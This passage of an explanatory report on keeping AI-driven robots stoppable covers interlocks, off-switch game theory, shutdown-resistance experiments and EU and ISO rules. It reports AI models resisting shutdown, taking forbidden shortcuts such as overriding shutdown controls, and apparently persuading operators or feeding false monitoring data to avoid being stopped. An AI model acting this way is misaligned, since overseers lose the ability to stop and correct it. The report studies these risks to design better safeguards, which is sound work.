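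Respondents most often chose "intelligent safeguards" as a remedy (72%), followed by a clear commitment from management (67%). Intelligent safeguards include cameras that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect when a safeguard has been defeated. A control that prevents the machine from starting after someone has defeated a gate switch is a sensible addition. Replacing the gate with cameras is more doubtful, because they depend on the same kind of image recognition whose errors the gate is meant to guard against.

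### The Therac-25, a machine sold without its old interlocks

Manufacturers can remove interlocks before a machine reaches its first customer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) did this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the case from lawsuits and government records.

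The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Its hardware could work without the computer, which was added for convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start, relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware protection. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died, and others were seriously injured.

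Investigators traced two of the overdoses, both at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, to an error in how the software handled corrections. After an operator entered the type of beam and its energy, the machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the entry within that time, one part of the software could register the change while another missed it. The machine then combined incompatible settings, and the software did not check for the mismatch.

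The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but nobody had recognised it. At the University of Chicago, which used a Therac-20 for teaching, fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class started, and then the problem disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented with the controls and found that certain ways of editing the entries triggered the error and blew the fuses. New students triggered it most because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Each time, the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

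The older interlocks had therefore protected patients so well that a lethal software fault looked like a minor electrical problem. AECL reused some Therac-20 routines in the new machine, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

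Hardware protection returned to the Therac-25 only after the accidents. AECL's first plan for correcting the machine included a circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software. A clinic in Vancouver had already added an interlock, which AECL described as redundant. AECL had told hospitals more than once that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming everything on one coding error, because fixing each flaw as it appeared did not make the machine safe. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons.

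Owners of humanoids may soon face a similar decision. Suppose a robot has worked behind an expensive barrier for a year without hurting anyone. This record shows that the robot and the barrier are safe together, but it is weak evidence that the robot is safe alone. If a separate speed limiter blocked three dangerous commands a week, the injury record would still be perfect, and removing the limiter would expose people to about 150 such commands a year. Before removing any safeguard, the owner should find out how often it has intervened and why. Keeping a log of interventions costs little, and in Chicago it would have pointed to the software long before anyone was hurt in Texas.

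### Hesitating at the switch

Even when nobody has removed a stop button, the person next to it may not press it. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) measured how long people take to switch off a robot they have just worked with. Each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with an iCat, a 38-centimetre-tall robot with a face that can show emotions. The robot gave some participants clever suggestions and others stupid ones, and it was either polite or pushy.

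The experimenter then told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off with a dial. The robot immediately begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the dial turned. Participants had read beforehand that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. The table gives the average time from the instruction until the robot was off.

| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
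|---|---|---|
| Unintelligent robot | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Intelligent robot | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

Turning the dial took only one or two seconds, so hesitation accounted for nearly all of the difference. Everyone eventually switched the robot off. The numbers are uncertain because the analysis covered only 38 people, and the group that averaged 34.5 seconds had just 8, whose times varied widely. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. The robot begged in every condition, so the experiment can't show how much the begging mattered.

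*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's schedule and playing a question-and-answer game with a robot. The robot behaved either socially, like a person, or functionally, like a machine. Participants could then choose whether to switch it off, and for about half of them it objected.

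Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot*, which quotes a report by The Verge, describes an experiment in which a robot told participants that it was afraid of the dark and pleaded with them not to switch it off. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot stayed silent. Because the sample was small, the true share of refusals among similar people could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. Participants were also free to choose, so leaving the robot on did not mean disobeying anyone.

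Horstmann and colleagues found that people hesitated longest when a machine-like robot objected, perhaps because its emotional plea clashed with its earlier behaviour. They had expected the longest hesitation when a sociable robot objected. If the finding holds, giving a robot a cold manner would not be enough to prevent hesitation.

Neither robot was dangerous, and in both experiments a person in another room secretly controlled it, so the results have little relevance to emergencies. Someone who saw a robot crushing a colleague would presumably press the button at once. The results are more relevant when an owner has begun to distrust an AI but the robot is behaving well and can explain why it should stay on. In that situation, a robot walking at 1 metre a second could leave the room during a delay of 34.5 seconds.

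People probably delay using these controls more often for practical reasons than out of sympathy. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo kept its service running for hours because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. A warehouse supervisor may hesitate because an immediate cutoff would make an expensive humanoid fall, or because a false alarm would halt production with everyone watching.

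Owners can make the decision to stop a robot easier by making stops less disruptive. A robot that kneels, keeps its memory and resumes work within a minute is much easier to stop on suspicion than one that falls over or loses its data. The stop should also silence the robot's speaker. Managers can write down in advance which events require a stop, and promise not to penalise anyone for a false alarm. An automatic stop avoids hesitation for events that a sensor can detect. No such sensor exists for a vague suspicion about an AI's aims, so that decision could go to someone who doesn't work with the robot every day and has no production target to meet.

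## Would an AI have reason to interfere with its off switch?

An AI can have a reason to interfere with its off switch even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't finish its task once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The reason can disappear if the AI aims to serve people and takes their pressing the switch as evidence that its plan is bad. The less owners can rely on this, the more resistance a cutoff has to withstand.

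### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a game between one robot and one person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It is considering a single action and has three choices.

- Act: the robot goes ahead without giving the person a chance to stop it. Disabling the switch counts as this choice.
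- Wait: the robot proposes the action and leaves the switch alone. The person then allows the action or switches the robot off.
- Switch off: the robot turns itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot is about to clear a workbench. Clearing it is worth +10 to the person if the bench holds rubbish (probability 0.6) and −10 if it holds unfinished work (probability 0.4). The expected value of acting is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the rubbish is cleared and the unfinished work is left alone, so the expected value is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

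The robot gains 4 by waiting because the person knows something it doesn't, even though nobody has given it a rule about obeying the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that bypassing a person who always judges correctly never helps such a robot, and does harm whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth

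0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

Waiting beats acting only while p is below 0.4. At p = 0.5, the person's choice is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, so a well-designed car should sometimes refuse to defer.

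### Why the robot has to be uncertain

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also uses a simplified version of the game, with one probability for the robot's belief and another for the person's reliability. If q is the robot's probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 10p. When q is above one half, waiting is better only if

p < 1 − q

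The right-hand side is the robot's estimate of the chance that it is wrong, so the robot defers only to someone it expects to make fewer mistakes than it would alone. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
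| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the person is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain enough about whether its action is right. A robot that is 99% confident does better by bypassing a person who is right 19 times out of 20. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a robot that has to infer what the person wants from a signal.

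Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty asks so often that it is of little use. Asking also takes time, and the game includes no penalty for delay. At 99% confidence, asking even a perfect judge adds only 0.1 to the expected payoff, so a robot that loses more than that by waiting would do better to act. In the game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

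A robot may also know things that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI with code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
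|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a rational user with the old version refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with the new version agrees. This policy is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user and an AI that shares the user's aims, the AI sometimes acts without asking under the best policy. If the AI could tell the user which code it had, asking every time would be worth 2. An AI can easily share one fact about a file, but a robot can't pass on everything its sensors record before each movement. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

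### Carey's objection

The robot in the game may be unsure what the person wants, but its uncertainty has to be correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what a programming error can do. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns a person's aims by observing them.)

In his example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one case in ten, the AI has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI is unsure only whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. A real loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the person can gain in the rest. Adding a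 shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

The workbench example has the same weakness. If the robot is 99% sure that the bench holds rubbish when the true probability is 60%, it calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and goes ahead. Acting is actually worth 2, and waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time would have been worth 5.5. A shutdown button is meant for cases where the AI is wrong, but here the AI's willingness to accept it depends on how accurately the AI judges its own chance of error.

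In Carey's example, a command that overrides the AI's choice restores control. The person asks for the safe action and shuts the AI down if it does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI that can avoid the situation in which the override works will do so, and the average result is negative again. Carey also tried changing the AI's rewards. An AI that gets a large reward for shutting down does so even when it is working properly. One that gets just enough to be indifferent behaves well if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, and badly if avoiding it slightly raises its reward.

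He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system has large errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes ranking shutdown and other safety goals strictly above the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them. The AI then doesn't need to doubt itself, but it must still have learned the ranking correctly and be able to recognise a stop command.

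### Would resistance be widespread or catastrophic?

AI models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in experiments. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports such interference in 3 of 10 trials on a physical robot dog. Researchers disagree about what causes this and how much it matters.

One explanation is that the models had ambiguous instructions. They were told to finish a task and then told of a shutdown that would prevent it, and the instructions did not always make clear which had priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. When warned that it must allow a shutdown, the model complied immediately in 84% of trials. When the instructions also stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It also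 complied when the message added that a newer model would replace it and when the shutdown came after the task was finished, although a drive to survive should have led it to resist in both conditions.

The result is good evidence against such a drive in that model, but it doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that resists to finish its work is following exactly the reasoning people worry about, and that clear instructions only outweigh that reasoning for now. Clear instructions don't always outweigh it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports large differences between 13 models across more than 100,000 trials. The models were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes,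 than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for robot makers, who would naturally put a permanent rule about stopping in the system prompt.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this shows they would do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad points out that the trials by Schlatter and colleagues all used one kind of task and involved no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model, Grok 4. He also questions the general argument that staying on helps with almost any goal, because an AI may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them.

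Thorstad also disputes the assumptions behind theorems that predict resistance. Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that expects better results from staying on will try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when asked. Similarly, he argues, a request from a worried person should make an AI think a disaster is more likely. Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that we can infer nothing from an AI's training about its goals in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad objects that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

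He argues persuasively that the evidence shows little about catastrophes. But his reply to Thornley works only if the AI cares about people's wishes and learns from their requests, and Carey's faulty AI doesn't learn from them. Robot owners also have to worry about failures much less severe than extinction. A warehouse with 500 humanoids would have a serious problem if the robots resisted one in every hundred attempts to stop them.

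*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such behaviour is in ordinary office and computing tasks. Ten models attempted seven tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or overriding a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, but when the approved method could not work, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210.

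All ten models are now behind the best available, and only some of the shortcuts involved shutdown. The increase is still relevant to robots, because stopping a robot during a job also blocks the approved way of finishing it.

Thorstad is also concerned about lost performance. One line of research trains AI systems to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. In a simple grid game, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long one offers far more coins. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax and doubts that it is justified if resistance is rare. A physical cutoff avoids this tax because it leaves the AI's goals unchanged, but it adds equipment expenses and interrupts work.

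### What physical separation changes

A cutoff outside the AI's influence works without its cooperation. In the off-switch game, such a cutoff removes the robot's option of acting without the person's consent. The robot may still calculate that it would do better by bypassing the person, but it has no way to do so.

Suppose again that the robot is 99% sure and the person errs 5% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, having to wait reduces the value from 9.8 to 9.4, a loss of 0.4. If the true probability is 60%, waiting raises the value from 2 to 5.5, a gain of 3.5. Making the robot wait therefore benefits the owner on average if the chance that it is this overconfident is more than about one in ten, which few owners of a new model could rule out.

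A hand-operated button wired to a pair of contactors is close to the small, verifiable module that Carey wanted, and it sits outside the software. But the off-switch game assumes that the person considers every action before it happens. An enabling switch comes closest to this, since the robot can move only while someone holds the switch. With an emergency stop, the robot acts until somebody notices a problem. The separation between button and software is also incomplete if the robot needs its AI in order to stop safely, as a humanoid does when the same AI controls its descent to the floor.

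Separating the stop circuit from the AI doesn't remove any reason the AI has to avoid being stopped. If it has such a reason and can't affect the circuit, its remaining option is to influence the person who operates the circuit.

### Persuading the person who holds the switch

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) warn that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. It could also supply false monitoring data, so that the operator of even a perfectly reliable contactor would see no reason to open it.

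Even a crude appeal can work. In the experiment with the pleading robot, Horstmann and colleagues report that only 1 of 42 people left the robot on when it said nothing, compared with 13 of the 43 who heard its plea. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. A current AI could instead give practical reasons that suit the listener, such as the cost of a missed delivery.

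A robot can persuade a person to allow a bad action without deceiving them. If it is wrongly 99% sure about the workbench, it would argue sincerely for going ahead, and it might argue well. The person's error rate is fixed in the game, but a persuasive AI can raise it, and most of the added errors will be bad actions that the person allows.

Owners can reduce this risk by giving the person at the switch information that doesn't pass through the AI, such as video from a separate camera. They can also write rules in advance for when to stop the AI, which leaves it less room to argue. The choice of person may matter too. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, the robot's plea did not measurably delay people with strongly negative attitudes to robots, but the sample was too small to justify choosing operators on that basis.

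### The AI that keeps running

An off-board AI keeps running after its robot stops. Even if it has no wish to survive, it might resist the stop because its task is unfinished, which is the usual reason for resisting. A planner that was moving boxes might send another robot just to be helpful, with no hostile aim. A stop should therefore also cancel the task, and the planner's instructions should say that it must not resume the work by other means.

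Stopping the AI itself is a separate, harder job. Colgan and colleagues describe increasingly drastic measures, from disconnecting the AI's accounts to cutting a data centre off from the electricity grid. The developer may be unable to stop copies that run on other companies' computers. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a copy could run in many more places. Cutting the grid connection may not work quickly, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost grid power.

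Shutting down an AI through legal means is also slow. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI at short notice, and that they would realistically have to go to court if a company refused to act. They exclude from their analysis an AI that can move to other computers faster than people can find it, because cutting the power would probably not stop it.

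## Which arrangement gives the most control, and do the rules require it?

For a robot that has to move around, the most control comes from combining three things that its AI can't change: a body too weak and slow to do much harm, a separate safety controller that can overrule the AI, and a power cutoff that people operate. From January 2027, European law will require many of these parts, but it mostly doesn't explicitly require them to be independent of the AI. China's mandatory standards for humanoids are still proposals.

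### Runtime assurance

An emergency stop usually acts after something has gone wrong, whereas runtime assurance uses a simple trusted monitor to override a complex controller before the machine leaves a safe region. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). Simplex repeats the following steps many times a second.

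1. Proposal: the untrusted controller, such as a VLA, proposes the next command.
2. Prediction: the monitor calculates where the machine would be, and how fast it would be moving, after carrying out the command.
3. Check: the monitor tests whether a simple trusted controller could still bring the machine to safety from there.
4. Decision: if it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the trusted controller takes over while it still has room to act.
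5. Return: the untrusted controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the safe region.

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre a second and is 0.7 metres from a shelf. The trusted controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so the robot needs v²/2a, or 0.5 metres, to stop. The AI's next command would speed the robot up to 1.2 metres a second over the next tenth of a second. The robot would then be 0.59 metres from the shelf but need 0.72 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and the trusted controller brakes.

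The trusted controller can be far less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to controllers built on large AI models, emphasizes that the trusted controller doesn't need to offer the same functions as the AI. On a wheeled robot, it may only need to brake.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on a robot that steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. A learned controller, trained to imitate examples, drove the robot along a path. The trusted controller was a conventional path-following program. The monitor tracked how far the robot had strayed sideways and how far its heading was off, and checked whether the trusted controller could recover from that combination of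 errors. The team did the slow part of the calculation for this check in advance.

They tested the system in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected the robot from the learned controller's mistakes. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The worst case matters more because a monitor that is late even once may miss its last chance to take over.

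The main weakness of runtime assurance is that the monitor needs trustworthy sensors. If the distance sensor in the shelf example reads 0.3 metres too high, the shelf is only 0.4 metres away when braking starts, and the robot hits it at about 0.45 metres a second. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but the monitor then takes over from the AI more often. The monitor also needs its own sensors, because an AI that supplies the distance readings could mislead it.

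Someone also has to define the safe region. This is fairly easy for speed and distance, but there is no known formula for hazards like dropping a phone into water. The region that Jäger and colleagues used described only the robot's position relative to its path, so a person standing on the path would need a separate check. For hazards that are hard to put into equations, Nesti and colleagues recommend a simpler "safety envelope", such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. They used one for a small rover.

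The design by Nesti and colleagues runs the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into several isolated ones, keeps them apart. Only the safety side controls the motors. They point out that a second computer can be too big, heavy or power-hungry for some machines. This is hardly a problem for a large robot, and a separate computer is the better choice if the owner distrusts the AI, because a flaw in the hypervisor could expose the safety functions.

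### Limits built into the body

Some limits need no monitor. If a motor can produce only a certain torque, no command can make it produce more, whether the command comes from faulty software or a hostile AI. Designers can limit four things this way.

- Torque: the force at a distance r from a joint is F = τ/r, where τ is the torque. A shoulder motor with 56 newton-metres to spare, after holding up the arm, can push with 80 newtons at a hand 0.7 metres away. That is about the weight of 8 kg. Only 0.2 metres from the shoulder, the same torque gives 280 newtons, so the arm can still pinch someone painfully.
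- Speed: the gears and the supply voltage set a motor's top speed. A 150 kg robot has 75 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre a second and 300 joules at 2 metres a second.
- Mass: at a given speed, a robot with half the mass has half the energy.
- Stored energy: a designer can choose a small battery, avoid pressurised cylinders and keep loads low. A 10 kg box falling from 1.8 metres releases 177 joules, compared with 49 joules from half a metre.

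Gears alone can't limit both force and speed, because a gearbox that halves the speed roughly doubles the force. A motor's power is force times speed, so a designer who wants to limit both has to choose a less powerful motor. An arm with at most 100 watts available can't move its hand faster than 1.25 metres a second while pushing with 80 newtons.

Many robots instead have strong motors limited by a software setting. The setting helps against ordinary errors, but anyone who can change it can remove the limit.

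Built-in limits also restrict useful work, since a robot that can't exert much force can't lift heavy boxes. Weak robots can still do harm, because eighty newtons is enough to injure someone with a knife, and putting a power bank in water takes almost no force. The sensible rule is to buy the weakest and slowest robot that can do the job, then use other controls for the remaining hazards.

### A wheeled robot with two arms in a warehouse

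Suppose a company wants a robot to carry boxes of up to 10 kg from shelves to packing benches. The robot weighs 150 kg, and its wide, heavy base keeps it upright without power. Its gears limit it to 1 metre a second, and each arm can push with 80 newtons at full reach, so two arms can lift a full box. The planner runs on a server in the building, and the VLA runs on the robot.

| Part | What it does | What the AI can do to it |
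|---|---|---|
| Motors and gears | Limit force and speed | Nothing |
| Safety controller | Slows or stops the robot near people, and checks for permission to move | Request a stop |
| Cutoff | Removes power from the wheel and arm motors | Request a stop |
| Raised thresholds at the exits | Block the wheels | Nothing |
| Key switch on the robot | Allows a restart | Nothing |

The AI may command destinations, arm movements and the grippers. It can't raise a limit, switch on motor power or update the safety controller's software. It may request a stop at any time.

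The safety controller is a separate computer between the AI and the motor drives, with its own laser scanners and wheel sensors. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot stops from full speed in 0.87 seconds and 0.53 metres. A person walking towards it covers another 1.4 metres in that time. The scanners must therefore detect people at least 1.9 metres away, or 2.6 metres if the arms reach 0.7 metres beyond the base.

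The controller also needs a permission signal from a box in the supervisor's office, and the box has no connection to the AI's server. If the signal is missing for half a second, the robot stops, so a supervisor can stop every robot in the building by turning one key.

During a stop, the motor drives brake the robot without the AI, and a hardware timer opens the contactors after one second even if the robot is still moving. Springs clamp the wheel and arm brakes. The grippers need power to open, so the robot keeps holding its box. The computers stay on to preserve their records. The warehouse's order system cancels the task so that the planner can't give it to another robot.

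How the robot restarts depends on why it stopped. If somebody walked past, it continues once the safety-rated scanners show that the area is clear. If somebody pressed a button or the permission signal disappeared, a trained person has to inspect the robot and turn its key. If the company stopped the robot because it distrusts the AI, a second person with no production target should also have to agree.

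This arrangement does well on independence because none of the stops needs the AI's cooperation. Its weakest points are the people with keys, whom an AI might persuade, and updates to the safety controller, which a technician should install by cable. It also does well on speed when the scanners detect the hazard, but a supervisor who takes five seconds to notice a problem lets the robot travel 5 metres.

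The robot usually stops in a safe state, since it can stand still without power. But if a person is trapped between the robot and a shelf, the brakes would hold the robot in place, so it needs a lever for releasing the brakes by hand.

The arrangement does worst on coverage, because the AI can still drop boxes, damage goods and act through any network connection it has. The company can close some of these routes by giving the planner access only to the order system. Persistence should be good, because passers-by don't cause stops that someone has to reset. The safety controller should also log every intervention.

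### The same design for a humanoid in a home

Most of this design works less well for a humanoid in a home. Cutting the power makes the robot fall unless a separate controller first lowers it to the floor. The safe region is much harder to define because a home has stairs, hot pans, pets and children who lie on the floor. Scanners set up to detect legs in a warehouse aisle might miss a child.

A home also has no operator on duty. A switch in the hall could send the permission signal, but people would soon bypass it if the robot stopped every time the Wi-Fi dropped. A remote supervisor could watch through cameras, but this would considerably reduce the household's privacy. Restarting the robot should require a key that children can't reach.

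Safety therefore has to depend more on the limits built into the robot's body. A 30 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres would release about 206 joules in a fall, a third as much as the 70 kg robot. It could carry laundry but not lift an adult out of bed, which is one of the jobs people most want a care robot to do. A wheeled robot with a low centre of mass would be a safer choice for any home without stairs.

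*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety. Fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards, which leaves gaps in the areas that matter for containment.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most workplace robots. The table compares its requirements with the warehouse design.

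| Part of the design | What the regulation requires | Independence from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, slow body | Manufacturers must first reduce hazards through the design itself, then add protection | Implied |
| Fixed safety limits | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard | Required |
| Stop | Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command | Implied |
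| Power cutoff | People must be able to disconnect a mobile machine's battery easily | Implied |
| Permission to move | An autonomous mobile machine must not operate if its supervisory function is inactive | Absent |
| Restart | Automatic restarts are allowed if they create no hazard | Absent |

The ban on changing safety settings comes closest to dealing with an untrusted AI. It expressly covers changes the machine itself generates, even while it is learning. The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It does not require a separate device to enforce this, so a manufacturer could try to comply with software on the same computer as the AI.

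The rules on stopping have a gap for mobile robots. An emergency stop must work at all times and in every mode, but the section of the regulation that requires this does not apply to driving. For driving, the regulation can require an emergency device with a control that is "fully independent" of the main stopping device. That requirement is written for a driver who uses both devices, so it is unclear what a robot without a driver needs.

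The rules on supervision apply to autonomous mobile machines "where relevant". A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, so it can't rely on the supervisor to avoid a collision. These limits are sensible, but the supervisor may use the controls only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and while the protective devices work. Read literally, this condition would block a remote stop just when the cameras or the protective devices have failed. If the video passes through the AI's computer, the AI could also make the stop unavailable by cutting off the video.

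Under a new requirement, protection against corruption, manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional changes, and the machine must record any intervention in its software. Control systems must also withstand foreseeable "malicious attempts from third parties". An AI that the owner installed is arguably not a third party, so this wording may not cover an attack from inside the robot. The requirement to protect software and data is broader because it applies regardless of who makes the change.

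The regulation is stricter about safety functions that use machine learning. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must take part in assessing it. Manufacturers can avoid this by keeping machine learning out of the safety functions, which gives them a reason to choose a design like the warehouse robot's, though the law doesn't require it. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

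The regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, where the least tested AI models are likely to control a robot. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home humanoid with Wi-Fi might count as such an appliance.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct obligations. The European Commission must instead add more specific requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The change was contentious for a long time and came at short notice, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

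The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which mention a stop button or a similar procedure. The Commission could use the requirements to state that the stop must work without the AI. The Machinery Regulation will be in force for up to 18 months before the new requirements apply.

### Cybersecurity in ISO 10218

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first to include cybersecurity. The first part of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers it "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to the foreword. One clause is about the robot's design and another is about its instruction handbook. This part therefore covers an attack that could move an arm or disable a stop, but not the theft of camera images. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* reports that the American version treats cyber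 threats as safety risks that companies must assess and reduce.

Cybersecurity measures mostly keep intruders out. The AI that runs a robot is already inside and has legitimate access to the cameras and motor drives, so a firewall between the factory and the internet does not restrain it. An owner can adapt them by treating the AI's computer as an outsider, so that the safety controller would accept only motion commands and stop requests from it.

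The standard also gives manufacturers a strong reason to build the stop from conventional parts, independent of the AI, because no current AI model could plausibly meet the required performance levels. ISO has separate clauses on mechanical, electromechanical and software-based ways to limit a robot's movement. Mechanical limits are the best protection against an untrusted AI because changing the software doesn't alter them.

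The first part of ISO 10218 does not cover robots in homes or the hazards of a robot moving around on a driverless truck. For the wheeled base of a warehouse robot, *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) points to ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. Robots that balance will not be covered until ISO 25785-1 is published.

Sharif, who co-runs the robot safety company 3Laws, argues that fixed cages no longer suit robots that keep learning new tasks. He wants software to adjust safety zones as people and robots move, with a predictable safety layer underneath the AI, like the warehouse robot's safety controller. He also prefers arrays of cheap, varied sensors to expensive safety-rated ones. Such an array could work if it were tested as a whole as rigorously as a safety-rated part, but that testing might cancel much of the saving.

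### China's humanoid standards

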